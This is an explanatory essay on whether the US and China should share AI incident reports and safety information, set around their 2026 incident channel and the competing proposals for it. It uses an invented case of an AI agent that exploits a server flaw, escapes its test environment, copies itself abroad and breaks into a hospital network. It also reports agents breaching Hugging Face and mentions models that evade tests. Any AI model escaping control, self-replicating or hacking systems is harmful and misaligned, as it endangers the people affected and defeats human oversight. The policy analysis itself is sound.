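# Should rival states share AI incident reports and safety information?

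## What could be shared, and what the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. The commitments came out of President Xi Jinping's state visit to President Donald Trump in Washington, and the two governments published them on 25 and 26 September. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest AI systems, and the two states compete for the lead. The agreement bears on a debate that officials and researchers had been having for several years about how much a government should tell a rival when an AI system fails, or when someone steals or misuses one, and how much of its safety knowledge it should share.

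Supporters of sharing argue that the harm from a runaway or stolen AI system would cross borders, while opponents argue that disclosures would help a competitor build stronger systems or mount attacks. The two sides often mean different things by "information", which can range from a two-line warning to complete instructions for breaking into a system.

### Terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. It defines an AI hazard as an event in which a system could plausibly have led to harm but has not, including near misses. If a laboratory catches an AI program trying to leave its test environment, that is a hazard because nothing has yet gone wrong outside, but a rival government might still want to know about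 it. The United States and China referred only to "incidents" in September and did not define the word, so it is unclear whether a near miss would count.

Incident reporting means telling an authority about an incident under a rule or a standing scheme, usually within one country. Incident notification is a quick, voluntary warning from one government to another about an incident under way. The channel of September 2026 (the incident channel) is for notification. Diplomats would class it as a confidence-building measure, a limited step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without requiring trust. Other examples include hotlines and advance notice of military exercises.

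Safety information is a wider category than incident reports. It includes everything people know about the risks of AI systems and how to reduce them, such as test methods, test results, discovered weaknesses and safeguards. Much of it is dual-use information, which helps protect against a danger but can also help someone cause it or build stronger systems. Unofficial experts from rival countries also exchange safety information, in meetings that diplomats call Track II dialogues. They often meet with their governments' knowledge, and can try out ideas that officials are not ready to endorse.

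### Four kinds of information

A hypothetical case shows how different these things are. Suppose an American laboratory is testing an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks on its own. The agent finds a previously unknown flaw in common server software, escapes its test environment and copies itself onto rented machines in several countries. From there it starts breaking into a Chinese hospital network to get more computing power.

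Within hours, Washington could send Beijing a short, urgent warning that an AI system has escaped from an American company and that this system, not the US government, is behind the break-ins from a list of addresses. The warning would include a phone number to call. It would disclose that something had gone wrong and roughly where, but nothing that would help a Chinese laboratory train a better model. The main harm to the sender would be embarrassment, though a hostile receiver could also exploit the emergency.

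Some weeks later the Americans could send a report on the sequence of events, the cause, the damage and how long the laboratory took to notice. Chinese developers could use it to check their own practice for the same fault. They would also learn how the American laboratory organises its tests, how closely it monitors its models and where that monitoring is weak.

The laboratory will also have test methods and results, perhaps from a trial that measures how readily a model tries to leave a closed environment. It can share the method without the scores. A method shows the receiver how to look for a behaviour and reveals little about any particular model, although a good test of a dangerous skill can also be used to train a model in that skill. The scores show how capable the newest American system is, which is valuable information for a competitor.

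States could also share technical details of weaknesses and safeguards, such as the flaw in the server software, the steps the agent took to exploit it, and the design of the filter the company builds afterwards. Anyone who knows about the flaw can repair their own servers or break into servers that haven't yet been repaired. A full description of the filter helps others copy it, but it also helps attackers get round it.

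The risk to the sender rises only roughly in that order. A flaw that every vendor has already fixed is safe to describe, while a single unpublished test score may be worth guarding. The risk also depends on who receives the information. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share software weaknesses that advanced AI systems had found. Such weaknesses are the most sensitive kind of technical detail, yet the US government wants them shared within the country.

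A Tsinghua University scholar makes a similar distinction, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. The scholar calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic" and proposes narrower items, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, talks on terminology, and a separate mechanism for communicating about incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington on the subject, also distinguished between two parts of the plan. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), these are alerts about serious incidents and an exchange of best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. Neither government committed in September to sharing post-incident reports or technical details.

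### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the declaration of the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, which recognised serious risks from the most advanced models and called for international cooperation. That month they also agreed to hold formal talks with each other, and in May 2024 their delegations met in Geneva for the first official dialogue on AI. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the outcomes as "modest".

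The talks were difficult partly because the two sides sent different kinds of officials. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes it to the Chinese side seeing the talks as another way to stabilise the relationship, much as it had seen climate talks, while the American side saw them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

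In August 2024, after Foreign Minister Wang Yi met the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, a Chinese press release pointed to a second round of talks, as Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted at the time. That round did not take place, but in Lima later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the new dialogue, describes Lima as the only concrete AI understanding the two countries had reached, and adds that the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. The new channel could end the same way if it depends on a few officeholders.

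In February 2025, the new US administration refused to sign the closing statement of the AI summit in Paris, which China did sign. Vice President JD Vance warned there against heavy regulation. For more than a year afterward, the two governments held no official talks on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) called this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents with advanced systems.

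### What changed in Washington

In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, and the two presidents agreed that their governments should talk about AI. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement a few days later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

A newspaper story from the week of the visit, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), calls the American shift a "surprise reversal" and attributes it to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic. Officials told the paper that there had been quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel. One senior official said that the White House wanted a channel for AI like those it already has in other areas. Another person, who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue with China, had found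 it far more laissez-faire and not very interested, but said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks."

The explanation comes from unnamed officials, but it is consistent with the administration's actions. In May, Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Quartz, 2026). The domestic group for sharing weaknesses found by AI followed an order Trump issued in June. According to Insurance Journal, the order reflected a worry that criminals or other attackers would use such models against hospitals, banks and power networks. Fear that American companies' models could be misused gives the administration a reason to want a contact in Beijing, whatever its view of the Chinese government.

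Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by ThePrint before the September talks, said the Chinese side doubted whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. Quartz reported that Beijing also wanted technical engagement this time rather than political talks. This was nearly the reverse of its approach in Geneva.

The administration had changed its mind about talking to China, but it still wanted to win the race. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC in November that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

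### The two texts of September

Bessent proposed the channel to Vice-Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, on 20 September, when the two trade teams met before the summit. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on the channel that weekend. As late as 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had finished their meetings "without a formal AI agreement". The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), some hours later, and the Chinese State Council published its own text the next day.

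*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, prints the American and Chinese passages one after the other, and they match almost phrase for phrase. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while Beijing announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

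The United States and China use different terms for these incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every sort, and he adopted it because he dislikes the usual one. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond human ability. In that sense, an "SI incident" might not have happened yet, although AI incidents happen every week. According to Berkowitz, the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese government then did not use it. The two governments probably mean the same thing and have each kept their own vocabulary. But Bessent has since spoken of "serious" incidents, a threshold that appears in neither passage. Whoever drafts the working rules will have to choose between a channel for the most advanced models and one for AI in general.

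Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted the September talks as the first. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry explicitly called them the first.

Much else is still unclear. Berkowitz immediately pointed out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would then have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, neither had been specified. Public statements also did not reveal who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). No deadline for a warning has been published either. If the agent in the invented case escaped tomorrow, an American official could not look up whether to call, whom to call or by when, and the Chinese official who picked up would have no agreed duty to answer,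 investigate or keep the matter quiet.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an early October commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account of China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved in the negotiations who said that time had been very short in September and that both countries meant to take up the specifics in November. The commentary lists what they should settle: which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control, which events a government must give notice of, how fast, with what information, and what follows if it fails to do so. It also argues for what amounts to reporting after the event, because without notifications there is no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

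At the same summit, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They announced no such document for AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the stress on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That remains a hope for the AI channel until someone assigns an office to it. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to "the competent department" without naming one, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

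### Shenzhen, and where the channel stands

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that a new round of AI dialogue with China had begun on Trump's instructions. He said the two countries were building a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). The dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before their release and maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

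Nine days later Trump and Xi met again, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump told the assembled leaders that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful handling, and that the United States would not let anyone control or stifle it. Reports differ on whether he opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, has "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state agency Anadolu, has "globalist regulation", and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also reports that he opposed global rules. "Globalist" seems likelier, if only because the two words sound alike and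 more than one outlet understood him that way.

Either way, the speech does not contradict the channel. A notification line does not restrict what companies may build, creates no international body and leaves each government to decide what to disclose. A president who rejects global rules can accept it without conceding much, which helps explain why the two sides could agree on it in September, and on nothing more ambitious. Trump's claim at the White House on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together is harder to reconcile with the speech. Sputnik's *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026) reports the claim, but the official Chinese account does not support it.

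That account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to communicate and coordinate more, to prevent AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control, and that Trump proposed cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". It does not mention the incident channel, the dialogue or joint rules. Bessent named a different result, an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and AsiaOne quotes him as insisting that competition had "nothing to do" with it. The three accounts of the hour-long meeting therefore differ on what it achieved on AI. That week was also bad for technical trust because the US Commerce Department had tightened access to advanced chips on the Monday.

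As of 5 December, there is no public sign that delegations met in November for the promised separate session on AI, or that the channel can be used to pass messages. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. The lack of news is weak evidence that no talks took place, because officials can hold them without a communiqué, and the "new round" that Bessent said had begun may consist of working contacts that neither side wants to publicize. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the next obvious occasion for either government to say whether the channel is in use.

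## The case for sharing with rivals

Supporters of sharing disagree about how much rival governments should tell each other and through which body, but most start from the same argument. An AI system that fails in one country, or is obtained there by people who would misuse it, can do damage in another. The affected country's government may mistake an accident for an attack. And since laboratories in both countries build similar systems, each can learn from the other's failures.

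The damage could spread in several ways. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describe an autonomous system that malfunctions, thieves who steal a leading model and spread it across the world's networks, and a hijacked system that attacks essential services in several countries. The economic effects could reach further than the software. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites two academics' warning that a cyberattack that stopped much of China's manufacturing would hit the rest of the world about as hard as the COVID pandemic did.

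Nothing on that scale has happened. A smaller case is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July 2026. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) attributes it to an autonomous swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. Both companies are based in the United States, so the case is evidence that AI agents can break into another organisation's systems, but not that one state's AI has harmed a rival. Such agents could probably break into a Chinese company's systems too.

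In the first hours of such a case, the victim's government may see only hostile traffic from the rival's territory. American and Chinese officials already tend to suspect the other's government of involvement in what its companies do. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of training their models on the output of American ones, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Beijing called the accusation groundless. Officials this suspicious would not readily believe that a Chinese model had escaped into American networks by accident. A prompt message from Beijing would give them a reason to check before retaliating, although they would still have to decide whether to believe it.

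Rivals must disclose more to learn from each other's failures than to warn each other. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, speaking at a Brookings event in October, gave examples of what the United States and China could usefully discuss: how to measure the risk of losing control of a model, how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test, and how to build a closed environment that actually contains it. Americans also have a selfish reason to want Chinese developers to get better at this. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Chinese companies let anyone download most of their models, so weak safeguards in those models can endanger Americans too.

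All this assumes the two governments fear the same failures. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, using 44 policy and company documents from the two countries. They read each document line by line in its original language, labelled the risks and remedies it discussed, and graded how closely the two sides agreed. They found strong or moderate overlap on several points, including worries about unreliable systems and algorithms that outsiders cannot inspect. The result is dated, because they collected the documents in April 2024 and the comparison prominently featured President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked. They also had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones.

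Elmgren and Koh point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In July 2026, Xi spoke publicly about "loss of control" of AI. The scholars in DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted at Stanford University, thought the phrase was new and interesting, but they were not sure that China's leaders share AI safety researchers' particular worry that a system might pursue aims its makers never gave it. This may not matter much for a warning line, because two governments can both want to hear about an escaped model even if they disagree about why it escaped.

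### Sharing through international bodies

China has argued since 2023 for sharing open to all countries. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls on every country to "enhance information exchange and technological cooperation on the governance of AI". It asks governments to assess risks, communicate about policy and share best practices, and it supports discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It contains nothing about incidents, warnings or emergencies.

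Beijing went further in July 2025. Clause 10 of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, proposes "the sharing of information as well as the development of emergency response" for "AI safety risks and threats", along with open platforms for best practices. Clause 11 makes the UN the main channel and supports two UN bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Clause 12 encourages the leading AI countries to build "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", so that one country could accept another's safety tests. This is the most demanding of the three proposals, because a regulator can hardly accept a foreign test without knowing how it was run.

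These clauses state aims but create no mechanism. They do not specify who would receive reports, which events governments should report or by when. Clause 10 does not make clear that governments would share the information with one another, so a state could plausibly claim to follow it by setting up a domestic scheme. The *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China, which covered the conference that issued the plan, called the plan's safety proposals detailed but its implementation unclear.

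The statement from the same conference a year later is the closest thing to a successor. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) summarises it as a call for more cooperation on AI governance, with attention to risk management and stronger safeguards for the most advanced models. In his speech there, as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi called for "early warning and emergency response systems", which could equally mean separate national systems or a shared one.

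China did create an institution that week, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European standards project in China, reports that eight more members have since joined, bringing the total to 37. WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Its three priorities are to build AI skills and access in developing countries, to match suppliers of AI with users, and to support the UN's work. Incident reporting is not among them, though the Council can set up working groups and could presumably create one for it. Most members, which include Belarus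 and Cuba, have limited AI capabilities of their own. The United States has not joined, so it would not receive a warning sent through WAICO today.

The UN's bodies include both rivals, but member states set them up to share knowledge about AI rather than reports of its failures. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all the UN's regions and publishes an annual assessment of the evidence. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the first assessment in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the panel's work. All 193 member states can attend the Global Dialogue, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says is meant for sharing best practices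 and lessons learned and for open discussions on governance.

At the Dialogue's first session, in Geneva that month, Costa Rica made a more practical request. According to a United Nations transcript, it proposed that countries work on shared terms, comparable risk classifications and "interoperable incident reporting" before the next session, in New York in May 2027. Interoperable here means that one country's reports would make sense in another's system. This was only one delegation's request, and Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet just once more. In the consultations before the Geneva session, governments were also the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

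The most detailed plan for international reporting comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere who have no power to carry it out. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on each state to start with a domestic authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would then draw up a global plan for severe incidents. An international body would bring them together and make sure states adopted a minimum set of measures, including a register of advanced models, disclosures about those models, and "tripwires", warning signs agreed in advance that trigger a response. Experts and the safety authorities would set up incident reporting and keep the list of approved practices up to date.

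The scientists want their body to go beyond reporting. Over time it could set standards and check compliance, and states could refuse market access to those that fell short. In the long run the scientists want an international regime that prevents anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe. Because rivals would not take each other's word for any of this, they also ask governments and philanthropists to pay for research into verification, meaning ways to check a developer's or a state's safety claims without exposing its secrets.

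Dong Ting of Tsinghua University makes a similar case in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore to work out together which capabilities need testing, what evidence developers should produce before release, and how outsiders can check that evidence without seeing trade secrets or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If such checks worked, governments could share test results they now have good reason to withhold. Dong and IDAIS both treat this as research still to be done.

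### A narrow channel between two governments

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a short report by IAPS researchers Godek and Elmgren, proposes something much smaller, a standing US–China forum with four functions. Officials would develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents. They would also routinely exchange information on risks, incidents and each country's own rules, set up procedures for notifying each other, and consult after an incident to review what had happened. The September agreement covers notification and a general exchange of views, so this design would add the shared definitions and the reviews.

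Elmgren and Koh focus on notification. They define an incident more narrowly than the OECD does, as a discrete event that endangers human life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The cause can be a malfunction, misuse, unexpected behaviour or someone compromising the system. A model whose performance slowly gets worse does not count. Their definition is broader than the OECD's in one respect, because it includes events that have not yet harmed anyone. The escaped agent in the invented case would qualify while it was still spreading, but an agent that the laboratory caught inside its test environment would not.

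Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel because they expect armed forces to break off contact sooner in a political quarrel. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, which already runs the US end of a nuclear message centre, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests models under agreements with leading laboratories. For China, they suggest that the foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, which reviews models before release. The regulator has technical staff and close access to senior leaders, so a message could reach someone who understands it without first going up the political hierarchy. Elmgren and Koh would also accept the regulator as China's lead agency.

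The Treasury has no place in this scheme, although Bessent has led for Washington so far. Godek and Elmgren include both military and civilian subgroups and would adapt existing defence channels for military AI. The two designs can coexist if the armed forces keep to military systems. But an official facing an unexplained attack may not know whether a military or civilian system is behind it, and therefore which line to use.

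Under the Elmgren and Koh design, states would notify each other voluntarily, and their messages would contain technical facts about the incident. They would use the channel to report shared dangers, such as accidents, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists. They would not use it to name who was responsible, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy. If an attack were clearly the work of a state, officials would deal with it elsewhere.

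This exclusion makes sense for accusations. A government that names a culprit often reveals how it knows, and governments would soon stop using a channel full of accusations. But in the invented case, Washington's warning would have to say that an escaped system, not the government, was behind the break-ins. That is a kind of attribution too, so the rules would have to let a government make such a statement about itself. They would also have to cover the period before anyone knows whether a state is responsible, when a warning is most useful.

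Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers to govern when officials use the channel and how it works in each case. They draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. The Forum's slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separate the continuous sharing of safety knowledge from incident reporting and response. The tiers probably follow a similar path, from routine contact to an urgent message to consultation about what to do. Elmgren and Koh want regular exchanges outside emergencies so that the channel works when an emergency comes.

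They also answer an American objection that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part. They argue that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it. This seems right, but it makes the channel depend on how worried each government is. If one came to think that only its rival's models were dangerous, it could demand concessions for taking part.

In July, Brookings published a different design by Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, in which technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce risks. The suggested subjects are cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and errors that could do catastrophic damage to essential services. The experts would discuss test procedures, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and ways to keep models within safe environments.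 Each side would describe what it does and adopt whatever it found useful from the other, without bargaining. Sheehan calls this approach "parallel". The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China to restrict its open models.

Elmgren and Koh want the IAPS channel to be a fast line for events, while MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings plan is for a slow exchange of safety information, "perhaps" with a promise to call when something urgent happens. Experts would learn more under the Brookings plan, but they would also be asked to reveal more about their methods. Either arrangement could begin with the "selective sharing" that Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, favours, according to China Daily. The two sides would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each must disclose.

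Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, told Lim and Kok that a notification mechanism does not require prior trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. Named contacts, emergency procedures and an agreed classification of incidents would help each side establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, however, told the same reporters that the talks would become substantive only once there was mutual trust.

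Sun's argument is more convincing for warnings, since a government can check a list of hostile addresses without trusting the sender. Chen's view fits test results and technical weaknesses better. Shared vulnerability explains why a government would want to receive warnings better than it explains why one would send a warning that embarrasses it. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thinks the two countries could easily set up such a mechanism but doubts they will use it effectively. He also sees no role in it yet for the companies, which would usually learn of an incident first.

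### What unofficial talks have produced

Track II dialogues have covered many of these ideas. Brookings and Sun's centre at Tsinghua have held meetings of experts on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander credit those meetings with helping prepare the official talks in Geneva in 2024. That is plausible, though both publish with Brookings, and the Geneva talks achieved little. In 2026 the same dialogue led to a Brookings report on AI risks from non-state actors, the subject Bessent raised in May. The overlap may be a coincidence, given the alarm over Mythos.

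IDAIS has mainly produced joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists. In an early one, from Ditchley in England, they called for coordinated action on AI risks. In the next, from Beijing, they named red lines that no system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or deceiving regulators. In Shanghai in July 2025, they renewed the call for red lines and asked for research into systems that are safe by design. The scientists' shared list of dangers gives officials some common vocabulary, but the statements have not led any government to accept a duty to report incidents.

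Chan, who works at one of the institutions that run such talks, argued in October that an official dialogue matters a great deal even if it starts small, because people on the Chinese side need a signal from their leadership before they can engage.

### Membership, speed and common rules

A bilateral channel leaves out most of the countries that an AI incident could hurt. If the agent in the invented case had copied itself onto machines in Brazil and Kenya, their governments would learn nothing from a channel between Washington and Beijing. Elmgren and Koh accept this for now, arguing that the United States and China lead in advanced AI and that fewer participants means fewer competing agendas. They would leave room for other countries to join later. Those who favour wide sharing reply, in effect, that safety concerns everybody and that two governments should not decide who receives the information.

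A narrow channel is better when speed matters. The Global Dialogue meets once a year and the scientific panel reports once a year, while an escaped agent can spread in hours. Even the existing US–China defence telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call, according to Elmgren and Koh. An international body could run a fast warning system if its members built one, as the IDAIS plan suggests, but that would first require working authorities in many countries. Delay matters much less for lessons learned after an incident, and a wide audience helps because more developers can fix the same fault.

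Supporters of sharing disagree most about where it should lead. The IDAIS scientists see it as a foundation for common standards and eventually enforcement, and China's Action Plan aims for a "widely recognized safety governance framework". MacCarthy and Schonander reject binding treaties and even shared norms as goals of the dialogue, but allow that the two sides might eventually discuss red lines after building some confidence. Elmgren and Koh want no enforceable commitments but would let the channel grow into deeper coordination.

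China has pursued both approaches. In 2026 it founded WAICO, supported the UN's work and agreed to a private line with the United States. The United States stayed out of WAICO, and at the Global Dialogue in Geneva its representative, a White House adviser, talked mainly about economic growth and AI adoption.

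## The case for withholding safety information or sharing it only with allies

American sceptics of sharing fear that it would help a competitor, while Chinese sceptics fear that Washington would use what it learned to justify more restrictions. Either fear can lead a government to share safety information with its allies but not its rival.

### Weaknesses that take years to repair

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that keeps internet messages and payments private, while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods.

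A software maker can often repair an ordinary flaw in days, but here everyone who relies on the weak methods has to move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers and does not have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the middle of 2027. Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 for their most important systems, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Until then, anyone who had the full method might be able to use it against systems that hadn't moved, so a government that gave it to a rival would be relying on the rival's restraint for years.

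Even admitting that a weakness exists helps an attacker a little, because it suggests that a search would succeed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the difficulty of warning the public without causing panic or helping adversaries. The first attempt at such a warning went badly. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. The same day, it joined two other agencies in saying that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Security experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was, and the price of bitcoin plunged.

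Washington gave different audiences different information. Anyone, including Chinese companies, could read the advice to change encryption. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery through classified channels, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not tell journalists which algorithms it affected. China therefore received advice that helps it defend itself, but not the details that would help it attack. This supports sharing some information with a rival and withholding the rest more than it supports telling the rival nothing.

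The usual objection to secrecy is that rivals will find the same things anyway. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argued, in the companies' paraphrase, that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Chinese models can do some of this work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), another Reuters story, describes a competition in which China published 119 proposals for new encryption standards and invited researchers worldwide to attack them. Researchers at a Finnish and a Chinese university compiled 556 findings from the first two months and credited Chinese models with helping to discover 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical.

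These were experimental proposals, so the result does not show that a Chinese laboratory could break the encryption in everyday use. The American discoveries are better evidence for Goldwasser's point, because if two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, a third could too. The companies have not said whether they found the same weaknesses. Withholding the methods probably allows time for repairs, and how much time depends on how far behind the Chinese laboratories are.

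Americans who want to send technical details to China would also have to consider a Chinese regulation in force since September 2021. It requires makers of network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them, possibly before a repair exists. It also forbids disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. In late 2021 engineers at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told its maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation in the United States. The ministry suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the regulation had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of unpublished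 flaws.

In the invented case of the escaped agent, a Chinese security company that worked out how the agent broke in could tell the maker of the server software, but the rule would apparently bar it from telling the US government directly, so Beijing would have to pass the details on. Chinese officials can point out that Anthropic and OpenAI also went to their own government first, and that US agencies keep some flaws secret for their own use. The American companies describe their report as prompt and cooperative, while a Chinese company has no choice about reporting. Either side should still assume that anything it sends to a company on the other side may reach that country's intelligence services.

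### Which safety research rivals could do together

Most safety information is less dangerous than a way to break encryption. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks a state would run by working with a rival in four fields. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, or help the rival more than the state itself. It might also expose other secrets, such as weak points in the country's digital infrastructure, or let the rival do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

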